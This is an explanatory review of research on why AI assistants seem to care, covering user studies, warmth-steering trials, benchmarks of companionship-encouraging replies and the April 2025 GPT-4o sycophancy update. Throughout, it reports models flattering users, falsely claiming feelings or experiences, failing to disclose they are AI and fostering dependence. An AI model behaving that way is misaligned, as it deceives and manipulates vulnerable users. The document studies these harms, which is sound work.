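| Component | What it means | Did participants find it in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasping someone's thoughts, situation or emotions | Yes |
| Resonating | Feeling emotions that match theirs | No |
| Caring | Being genuinely concerned for them | No |
| Expressing | Showing support and acceptance in words | Yes |
| Helping | Giving useful advice, or disagreeing when appropriate | Yes |

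Almost all participants described AI empathy as a programmed imitation. One said you get to "fake yourself into believing" in it because that is more comforting. They still told the chatbots more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, and said this was because the chatbots were understanding and helpful.

Participants credited the AI with understanding but not with caring, although both are supposed to happen inside the listener. This is probably because a user can check understanding. If the helper tells the pupil that hearing about the quarrel from somebody else upset her more than the quarrel itself, she knows whether that is right. Participants mentioned such evidence, including replies that went beyond their own words, referred to an earlier detail or contained a perceptive question. Accepting words can also have much of their effect just by appearing on the screen, because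 the pupil can see that the reply doesn't reproach her. But she can't tell from any wording whether anyone is concerned about her, because that is a fact about the speaker.

Yet people also report feeling cared for. A 47-year-old man in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a study of ChatGPT users, said he "felt cared for and listened to" even though he wasn't talking to a human. Perhaps people who understand and accept us so often care about us too that we feel cared for whenever we feel understood and accepted, whatever we believe about the program. The interviews can't test this. Cao and colleagues also recruited only people who had already felt empathy from a chatbot, so their study can't show how common the feeling is.

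Some people sense care in a program they know is a program, but for others that knowledge spoils the effect. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* describes people who used a chatbot designed to help them rethink stressful situations. One could tell that it was a bot but felt it was "trying to be understanding". Another wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", and a third objected simply because it was not a real person.

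### What an accurate summary is evidence of

Suppose the pupil tells her older sister about the quarrel while the sister is revising for an exam. The sister puts down her notes, listens for twenty minutes and accurately sums up what hurts, which is that the friend told everyone else first. She had to give up revision time and follow and remember a rambling story. People seldom go to such trouble for someone they don't care about, so the accurate summary is good evidence that she cares.

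Bayes' rule shows how good. The odds that the sister cares, after the summary, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(accurate summary | she cares) ÷ P(accurate summary | she doesn't)

If a caring sister would manage such a summary four times in five, and an indifferent one only once in five, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the summary multiplies the odds that she cares by four. The homework helper might produce an equally accurate summary 95 times in 100, but it would do so whether or not anything in it resembled concern, because it doesn't have to give up anything else to attend to someone. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so the odds don't change. These figures are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 for any program that summarises well whether or not it cares. The summary is still good evidence that the helper's next suggestion will be relevant.

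People readily apply this reasoning when a human was supposed to make the effort. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* reports interviews about short supportive messages that clinics send to patients at risk of suicide. Most of the young people disliked the idea of AI drafting them, even if a clinician approved the messages. One said of a teacher who had used AI to write a school recommendation, "it hurt a little bit." *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a similar effect in an experiment. The more participants suspected AI editing in a message labelled as human, the less empathetic they found it. The same paper reports that people given the choice still went to a human for empathy.

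The teacher disappointed the pupil by avoiding an effort the pupil had expected. A homework helper can't disappoint anyone this way because nobody expects effort from it. Its attention is poor evidence of care because it takes no effort, but for the same reason people find it easier to accept and are more willing to confide. A 20-year-old man who talked to ChatGPT about his father's death said he opened up more because he "didn't feel I was being a burden". He would have had reason to worry about that with a friend.

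### Who is more prone to it

Loneliness seems the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites a 2008 experiment by Epley and colleagues in which participants attributed more mind to machines after being told they were the type to end up alone. This is evidence of a cause, because the researchers introduced the prospect of loneliness themselves, but a sudden fear of ending up alone differs from years of loneliness.

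Guingrich and Graziano's own study suggests that the difference matters. They randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Before assigning anyone, they measured loneliness with a standard questionnaire and asked how strongly participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". Later, participants rated how much consciousness, feeling and human likeness they saw in the chatbot or the game.

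Among the 78 people who completed the Replika condition, loneliness at the start was almost uncorrelated with these later ratings (0.03), while the wish for company was moderately correlated with them (0.40). The wish for company did not predict how people saw the word games, although some players attributed a little mind to those as well. This fits the third cause that Epley and colleagues proposed, as long as that cause is an active wish for company. Guingrich and Graziano point out that people who have been lonely for a long time may come to distrust others and stop looking for company. In interviews for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, people who used language models for company or support kept saying that the time of day they turned to chatbots was "when I'm alone," which sometimes just meant a gap between a meeting and a date.

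The correlation doesn't prove that wanting company makes people see a mind in a chatbot. The researchers measured the wish first, so the chatbot can't have created it, but some other trait could cause both. One candidate is attachment anxiety, the fear that other people will not be there when needed. Guingrich and Graziano cite a 2016 study by Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci in which it predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. Opinions about AI also matter. When Guingrich and Graziano tested 29 traits together, using a method that discards weak predictors, only the wish for company and five prior views about AI or robots remained. The study had few participants and used a product designed as a companion, so this list is only a starting point for research on assistants.

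There is less evidence about younger adolescents, because the trials discussed so far studied adults, except for an experiment on the style of replies that recruited adolescents. There is reason to expect young people to be more susceptible. Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, observes that people confide in chatbots partly because a chatbot won't tease them or turn the whole school against them. A fifteen-year-old has more reason to fear this than most employed adults, so the relief that Raveendhran and Foulk measured could be greater at that age. But this is an inference from adults, and adolescents may not accept sympathy from every source, since some young people disliked the idea of AI-written care messages.

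### What an AI label costs a reply

If knowing that they are talking to a program protects users, a reply should affect them less when they are told it came from an AI. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) tested this by separately varying who wrote a reply and who the recipient thought had written it. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

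The two effects were of similar size, so the label cancelled the AI's advantage. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which reviews the study, notes that AI and human replies made people feel equally heard and understood when both were correctly labeled.

Another study, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found the same penalty. People rated advice as 0.27 standard deviations less empathic if they thought an AI had written it. A typical reader of the "human" version rated its empathy higher than about 61% of those who read the "AI" version. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as the work of an AI alone.

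This can be true even though Raveendhran and Foulk's participants felt better when they thought an identical message came from an AI, because the studies measured different things. An AI label can make a message feel less empathic and also make its recipient less afraid of being judged.

All of these experiments compare a reply labelled "AI" with one labelled "human", so the penalty they find is the loss people feel when they think a program wrote to them instead of a person. The pupil never thought a person was writing to her, so she could not feel that loss. To predict how she would react to a banner, a study of labels would have to compare a banner with no banner, using participants who already know they are talking to a program.

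### Reminders that the assistant is not human

Almost everyone who uses a chatbot in a study knows it is a program. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a trial, with about 1,500 participants, of chatbots that argue for a policy. Of the participants who saw no AI label, 98% still said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

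Reminders could help even users who haven't forgotten that they are talking to a program. Most of the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed had doubts when they stopped to think, and a well-timed reminder might prompt them to do so. According to Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*, New York law requires companion apps to remind users, at intervals of no more than three hours, that the app isn't a person and can't feel emotions as people do.

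Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo argued against relying on such reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they already know the chatbot isn't human. Many confide in it because it isn't human, and confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could encourage the dependence it is supposed to prevent.

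The researchers also fear that reminders could cause distress. Other research describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person. A reminder may only emphasise how alone someone is if they feel that nobody else supports them. At the extreme, a vulnerable person might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own. Campos-Castillo says that this wish appeared in the last message of a young person who died by suicide. The researchers do not oppose all reminders. They expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations, and call for research on how to word and time them.

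Their argument draws on studies of attachment and disclosure but does not include a trial of reminders. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar trial. They recruited people who had been in a dispute, for example after excluding someone from something, and had them discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had been told to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no banner or one of three banners, which stayed above the conversation throughout. The final sample was 2,610 people.

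| Banner | Trust in the chatbot and wish to use it again | Feeling understood, accepted and cared for | Belief that one was in the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Warning that it may agree with users even when they are wrong | Slightly lower | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| The same warning, plus the harm to relationships and well-being | Slightly lower | No detectable change | No detectable change |

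The warnings slightly lowered the chatbot's scores on the measures of trust and return, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not make people feel less cared for, or more willing to apologise to the person they had fallen out with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes the user's considered opinion of the AI, but that the flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which the warning does not change.

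For ordinary users, the trial counts against both sides of the argument about reminders. The plain banner neither weakened nor strengthened the sense of care, and it did not make people keener to return. The researchers designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.15 of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller one. The participants were also paid volunteers in a single short conversation, and a fixed banner is easy to ignore, unlike a message that interrupts someone in the third hour. Isolated people who are already attached, the group Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about, might respond quite differently.

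A label seems to have more effect when it tells users something they didn't know. The trial of chatbots that argue for a policy also tested a notice disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that this notice did reduce persuasion. The pupil already knows that the helper is an AI, so a banner saying so would probably leave her feeling just as understood. She may not know that the helper won't notice if she never comes back, or that no adult at the school will necessarily learn she was upset, and a label could tell her. None of these trials tested such a label, and if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, it could be hardest on the pupils who have nobody else to tell.

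## Which kinds of reply make an assistant seem to care?

When a pupil mentioned a quarrel with her friend, an AI homework helper replied, "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful. I'm here for you." The reply expresses sympathy, treats her feelings as reasonable and promises that the helper will be available. These signs of caring remain in the reply even when a banner identifies the helper as an AI.

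Most of the examples below come from three studies of replies like this one. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) asked adolescents and their parents to compare a warm chat with a plainer one, both written by a language model. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) and *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested how assistants respond when users become personal.

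| Cue | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First-person feeling | "I hate that happened to you" | Kim and colleagues |
| Validation | "those feelings are valid and important" | Kaffee and colleagues |
| Promise of availability | "I'm always ready to listen" | Kaffee and colleagues |
| Claimed experience | "I'll step outside for a few minutes to regroup" | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Praise | "That's super brave of you!" | Kim and colleagues |
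| Personal question | "Is there anything on your mind right now you'd like to talk about?" | Kaffee and colleagues |
| Recalled detail | "Did you and your friend make up after Friday?" | Invented example |

Some of these cues are about the assistant and others are about the user. A chatbot has no body, so a reply in which it steps outside to regroup is false. Validation and recalled details are about the user, and they can be accurate even if the program feels nothing. The pupil's distress, for example, is reasonable, and she did fall out with her friend on Friday.

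A promise to be available is partly true. The helper will answer at any hour, but only while the school keeps paying for it.

### Two chats about a group project

Kim and colleagues tested how wording affects people close to the pupil's age. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 through CloudResearch. Nine in ten of the children had used ChatGPT, and 58% had tried a companion app. Each parent and child read two short chats, in random order, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

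The researchers had GPT-4.5 write both chats, one with an AI that acts like a best friend and the other with an AI that is caring but makes clear it has no real feelings. They call the first style relational, meaning its wording signals warmth and commitment, and the second transparent.

In its first reply, the relational chatbot says, "Oh no, that must've really hurt! Feeling ignored is the worst." The transparent one calls the situation challenging and adds, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". Both replies recognise the hurt, but "Feeling ignored is the worst" sounds like a person speaking from experience, while the transparent chatbot denies having feelings. Later, the relational chatbot says that it cares and is proud of the student, and promises, "I've got your back no matter what happens."

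When asked which chatbot they would talk to, 66.8% of adolescents chose the relational one, 13.8% chose the transparent one, and the rest thought both equally good. Parents, choosing for their child, preferred the relational chatbot less often (53.4%) and the transparent one more often (28.8%). These figures exclude anyone who was unsure or wanted neither. Of all 284 adolescents, about 60% chose the relational chatbot, 12% chose the transparent one, and nearly 10% didn't want to chat with either.

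The adolescents also rated each chatbot on five-point scales. They found the relational one emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83), more human-like (4.03 against 3.30) and more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64). Ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly after statistical adjustment (4.29 against 3.88). Kim and colleagues conclude that relational wording mainly changes how adolescents feel about a chatbot, not necessarily how useful they think it is.

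That conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment. The raw gap in helpfulness, 0.41 points, is larger than the gap in trust, which was significant. With about 280 people rating both chats, a gap of that size would normally be easy to detect. The adolescents may therefore have found the relational chatbot more helpful too, although its advantage in emotional closeness was about twice as large.

Those who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one. They also reported more stress and anxiety, but their anxiety was about average: they scored 51.3 on a scale where the average young person scores 50. Those who preferred the transparent chatbot, a group of only about 35, were unusually calm, with a score of 44.9. The study can't show whether anxiety makes relational wording more attractive or something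 else explains both.

Its largest limitation is that the participants read somebody else's conversation. Being told "I care" after describing one's own bad day may have a much stronger effect than reading it in a script, or it may seem more obviously hollow.

The two chats also differ in several ways at once. The relational one combines feelings, validation, praise and promises, while the transparent one never uses the word "I" and refers to the AI in the third person, which is an odd way to talk to a child. The student's lines differ too, since one chat begins "Today was awful" and the other "Today wasn't good". Nobody saw a chatbot that spoke naturally and warmly while saying it had no feelings, so the experiment can't show whether adolescents would like that just as much.

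The comparison between parents and children is also flawed because their answer options were worded differently. The children chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", but the parents' options described the chatbots as a friendly "best-friend" and an honest "helper". The word "honest" alone could have persuaded some parents to choose the helper.

### Adjusting a model's warmth

Kirk and colleagues avoided some of these problems by having people talk to an AI themselves, for up to a month. They studied relationship-seeking behaviour, in which replies contain claims of feelings or experiences, self-disclosure, or expressions of personal investment in the user. They used a steering vector to increase or decrease this behaviour in a model.

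As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to those numbers while the model is running:

h → h + λv

Here h is the list the model has computed, v is the steering vector, and λ (lambda) is the multiplier that sets how much of the vector to add. At +1 the researchers add one full copy of the vector, and at +0.5 they add half. At 0 the model behaves as usual, and at −1 they subtract a full copy, which makes it colder and more formal.

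To find the vector, the researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, but one was relationship-seeking and the other relationship-avoiding. The researchers then adjusted the vector, without changing the model (Llama-3.1-70B), until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

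Written instructions could also have made the model warm, but they are harder to adjust in small steps, and users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the warmth of models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's warmth shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that higher steering multipliers made the model seem more relationship-seeking without making it noticeably less coherent.

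In the month-long trial, the 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five multipliers, from −1 to +1. They also assigned half the participants to discuss their emotional and personal lives and half to debate government policy. Half the participants had a model that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other adults had one session and answered more questions about a month later.

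The table compares people who had the two warm versions (+0.5 and +1) with people who had the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1) over the month.

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (no detectable difference) |
| Perceived understanding: feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
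| Separation distress: sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Reliance on the AI for problems and advice | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

The largest effect was on whether people saw the AI as a friend or a tool, although the average participant still put it closer to a tool. People had formed this judgement by the end of the first week, and it then stayed about the same.

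Warmth had no detectable effect on participants' psychosocial health, measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this advantage also shrank during the month. A single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on whether people intended to seek AI companionship a month later.

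Average agreement with the statement about sadness, the measure of separation distress, was above 40 out of 100 across all versions. Even people who talked to a cold, formal program every day reported some sadness when the week ended. Some of them may simply have regretted the end of pleasant paid work, since participants earned £12 an hour and 93% said they enjoyed the study. That can't explain the six-point difference, because both groups earned the same. These results suggest that warm wording adds to a feeling that regular conversation produces anyway.

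These comparisons are also between warm and cold versions rather than warm and ordinary ones, so making an assistant a little warmer than usual would probably have smaller effects.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range of multipliers, but the warm versions probably still agreed with people more, and some of those people's feeling of being understood may have come from that.

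### Topics, memory and goodbyes

Discussing emotional matters instead of policy raised reliance by 8.61 points, about three times as much as warm wording did. But it raised perceived understanding by 3.52 points, about a third as much as warm wording did. Someone who consults a cold assistant about a divorce could therefore come to rely on it without ever seeing it as a friend.

Memory had surprisingly little effect, although participants noticed it. They rated how well the AI seemed to remember them at 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without. They also saw an AI with memory as slightly more of a friend, by 2.98 points, but memory did not make the AI more likeable, engaging or helpful. Most of its other effects were too small to detect.

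Warm wording may make a reply seem personal even when it includes no recalled details. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them. But the trial tested summaries of short daily chats over a month, and the results may differ for an assistant that remembers a user's mother's illness for a year.

When participants could choose whether to say goodbye to the AI, those with a moderately warm version did so most often. The average for the two warm versions was not clearly higher than for the two cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who did, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A formal reply to a heartfelt farewell may have felt like a snub, which would mean that people can feel rejected even by an assistant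 that never expressed warmth towards them.

### Why moderate warmth attached people most

Attachment peaked at +0.5 rather than at the warmer +1, so more warmth did not always produce more attachment. Engagement also peaked at +0.5, as did the tendency to see the AI as a friend and the wish for AI companionship in future.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the theory that people find robots unsettling when they look almost human. Excessive displays of emotion or claims of lived experience may similarly go beyond what people will accept from a machine. Based on the preliminary study, participants probably did not dislike the warmest version merely because it was less coherent.

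The difference between cues about the user and cues about the assistant suggests that moderate warmth is effective because it rarely gives users a reason to think about what they are talking to. Most participants knew that AI has no childhood and no bad days at work, so a reply that mentions the assistant's own bad day is visibly false and reminds them that they are talking to an AI. "That sounds exhausting, and I'm glad you told me" is much easier to accept. The trials did not vary the cues separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

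Ordinary assistants seem to be fairly close to the level of relationship-seeking that creates the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test messages to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the trial's model would be at a multiplier of 0.28, roughly halfway between its usual manner and the +0.5 version.

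### Liking it less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but someone may keep gambling long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of this split, measuring liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting by separation distress.

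In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. Over the same month, separation distress rose in every group, and faster among people with warmer versions.

The researchers then examined the trends in each participant's liking and wanting. Both increased for 45.2% of participants and decreased for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more but want it less. The remaining 23.0% showed the worrying pattern of coming to like the AI less but want it more. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. There was one more for every 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version to people who debated policy with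 a cold one.

These results are an early warning rather than evidence of addiction. The classification depends on whether each trend went up or down, so a slight decline in liking is enough to put someone in the worrying group. On average, liking fell by a small amount, about three points over the month, and people still found the warm versions more engaging at the end. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, and being sadder at that point is not in itself a sign of dependence.

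The results show a problem with judging assistants by first impressions. A company that asked people to rate a single conversation would find a strong preference for the warm versions but miss most of the decline in that preference.

### What ordinary assistants write

A steering vector can make a model warm, but assistants also produce many of these cues without steering. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large. Another model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of them. Some conversations were about friendship or coping with stress, and others were about careers or practical matters such as planning a trip.

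Three AI judges then looked for fourteen signs of human likeness in each reply, including claims to have emotions, a body, a personal history or relationships, as well as empathy and validation towards the user. The researchers counted first-person pronouns automatically.

Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of the messages from all four models. Claims about the assistant itself, such as that it has a body, were much rarer. The models therefore mostly produced cues about the user, which users have the least reason to disbelieve. Human-like behaviour was most common in the conversations about friendship and coaching.

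The simulated users' opening messages, though, came from questions that the researchers had designed to draw out human-like replies, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" People seldom ask such questions when they use an assistant for everyday tasks, so the rates are probably lower in that setting.

For nine of the fourteen behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first reply, so tests of a single reply miss a lot. This does not show that assistants become warmer as a conversation goes on. If a rare behaviour were equally likely in each of five replies, about 80% of its first appearances would come after the first reply by chance.

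The researchers also found that a reply was more likely to contain human-like behaviour when the previous reply did. One such reply might lead to another, because a model continues from the text already in the conversation. Alternatively, some conversations may be more personal throughout.

To check that these behaviours affect real people, the researchers had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini instructed to show either many of the behaviours or few. People rated the version that showed many as more human-like, at about 4 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the other. They also described it in more human terms afterwards. The researchers did not ask them whether they felt cared for.

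### When the user is already attached

Kaffee and colleagues tested what assistants do after a user has expressed attachment. They analysed 53 Reddit posts about companionship with AI and sorted the behaviour users described into kinds, such as giving the AI a name or preferring it to people. Language models then wrote 368 messages covering 31 of these kinds. One kind, called "growing from a tool", closely matches the path from asking for help with tasks to confiding. In one example, a user who used to ask for random facts writes, "now it feels like I come to you for comfort."

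The researchers sent the messages to Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 Sonnet, and used another model, Qwen-3, to label the replies. All four models encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. A reply could set a boundary by, for example, recommending other people or pointing out that the model was software. Gemma-3 encouraged companionship most and Phi-4 least.

A single reply can contain both a disclaimer and the kind of wording the disclaimer is supposed to correct. When a user wrote that the AI was the only one who truly understood them, Gemma-3 replied that it didn't experience things as humans do, then added, "It really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)".

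Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are most vulnerable. Their results support this better for some models than for others. Claude-4 Sonnet often resisted being treated as a friend or partner, but it set few boundaries when users disclosed loneliness or distress, fewer than o3-mini and Phi-4 did. Some replies counted as encouraging companionship, such as a follow-up question to someone who is grieving, would be ordinary kindness in another setting.

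### Newer models

All of those models are now old. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including some released in September 2026. The researchers wrote a code of conduct with input from psychologists and online safety specialists. Under the code, an assistant should not claim emotions or a personal life, flatter users, or present itself as a replacement for human company. It should make clear that it is an AI when a user seems to be treating it as a real person. The researchers collected 969 opening messages, a third written by real ChatGPT users and the rest adapted from real messages, and checked each reply against the relevant rules.

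The best models have improved quickly. xAI's Grok-3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, broke them in 13.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 broke them in 28.6%, hardly better than an earlier Opus model from February. The open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%. Giving models more time to reason did not help.

The researchers chose messages that had already led at least one older model to break a rule, so these rates don't describe everyday use and are more useful for comparing models. Across all 26 models, two of the most common failures were not disclosing that the assistant was an AI and presenting it as a substitute for human company, both at 63%. Flattery followed at 54%. Even Grok-4.7 failed to disclose its identity in 53.1% of the relevant checks. For someone like the pupil, who already knows that the helper is a program, the other two failures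 probably matter more.

A reply can validate a user's feelings and ask a kind question without breaking any of these rules, so an assistant could follow them all and still be warm enough for people to become attached to it. A fall in rule-breaking therefore doesn't mean that assistants have become cold.

Most of these checks concern the first reply, but the pupil typed for twenty minutes. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in longer conversations of up to twelve turns. Another model played four users, one of them a 22-year-old student who began by asking about a homework assignment. Each simulated user gradually treated the assistant as more human, grew fonder of it and came to depend on it in some conversations but not in others.

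When the user did all three, six of the eight models encouraged the relationship significantly more than in the comparison conversations. The simulated users had instructions to keep pushing even if the assistant resisted, so this tests how the models respond to pressure rather than to typical use.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Two AI judges scored every conversation and reached opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons, though they agreed on how the models ranked. Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies, even when they differed greatly in size. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that a company's choices, including how it trains its models, affect this behaviour more than a model's size does.

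## Why do models trained to help with tasks sound caring?

An assistant's caring tone comes partly from post-training and partly from the text the model learns from before that.

### Consolation in the training text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. That text includes condolence letters, replies to strangers on divorce forums, and novels in which one friend sits up all night with another. To predict it well, the model must be able to continue "My dog died this morning" the way a kind person might. It must also be able to continue an insult or a sales pitch, so at this stage it has no consistent tone.

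Post-training selects one character, the assistant, from all the characters the model could play. Developers want this character to be helpful, honest and harmless, but those aims leave much of its behaviour unspecified. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes an argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and that patterns from the training text fill the gaps. A developer may never have considered how the assistant should respond to a pupil's quarrel with her friend, but the training text contains many examples of helpful people responding to that sort of news.

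In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) investigated which of those people the assistant resembles. They had three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 240 questions as each of up to 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard. For each character, and for the model's usual self, they averaged the lists of numbers that represented the answers inside the model. Subtracting the average for the characters from the average for the usual self gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Consultants and evaluators lie towards one end, and ghosts and bards towards the other.

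The researchers then added this direction, as a steering vector, to two models that had received no post-training. Such models can't hold a conversation, so the researchers gave them the beginning of a sentence to finish, such as "My job is to". With the direction added, the models more often described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant. When they completed "I would describe myself as", they more often used words like "friendly" and "kind".

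Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant is mainly inherited from helpful human characters already in the model, and that it acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from completions of a few short openings. But if they are right, a homework helper might sound like a counsellor because the model learned what helpful people are like partly from text about counsellors.

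### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Post-training can then strengthen the tone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether responses are correct, whether they are safe, and whether users like them.

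Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about a spreadsheet. Both give the correct formula, but one begins, "That sounds frustrating, let's sort it out." Raters choose the warmer answer 60% of the time. Developers commonly train a separate reward model to turn such choices into scores. In the usual formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other:

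score(warm) − score(plain) = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Although four raters in ten preferred the plain answer, the warm one now scores higher every time. A model that always wrote the highest-scoring answer would always be warm. Developers usually prevent training from going that far by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. A weaker penalty lets the model move further. If the model starts out writing the warm answer half the time, the odds of a warm answer after training are 1.5ⁿ to 1, where n is one divided by the weight of the penalty.

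| Strength of optimisation (n) | Odds of a warm answer | Share of warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

At the strongest setting, almost everyone gets the warm answer, including people who would have chosen the plain one. The warm tone can also spread beyond spreadsheets, because the same network produces every reply. If raters like sympathy in some conversations and don't mind it in others, the scores don't train the model to leave it out.

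Both answers in this example were correct. If the warm answer contained an error that raters missed, they would presumably choose it just as often, and training would reinforce the error along with the warmth.

These figures are invented, and real training combines many signals. Human raters can't be the only cause. Ko and Geiping note that researchers generally trace sycophancy to training on human preferences, but that it also appears in models trained on feedback from an AI applying written principles. That AI learned from human text too.

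### Judging warmth too early

Raters usually judge a reply within minutes, while people may use an assistant for years. Kirk and colleagues point out that this difference matters because the appeal of warmth fades. In their trial, the warm versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4.

Emotional conversations also made a better first impression, but it didn't last. In the first session, people who discussed their own lives rated the AI 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than people who debated policy. Over the whole month, they rated it no more engaging and 4.3 points less helpful.

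Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. The spreadsheet example allows a rough estimate of the effect. If the gap between the two scores shrank in the same proportion as the lead in engagement, raters would choose the warm answer about 54% of the time instead of 60%. With the strongest optimisation in the table, the model would then be warm in 81% of its answers instead of 98%. Waiting a month before asking people would make plain answers more common, but strong optimisation would still turn a very slight preference for warmth into the model's usual manner.

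### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of a case in which user approval had too much influence on a model's behavior. On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, which many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users were then using. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

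The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

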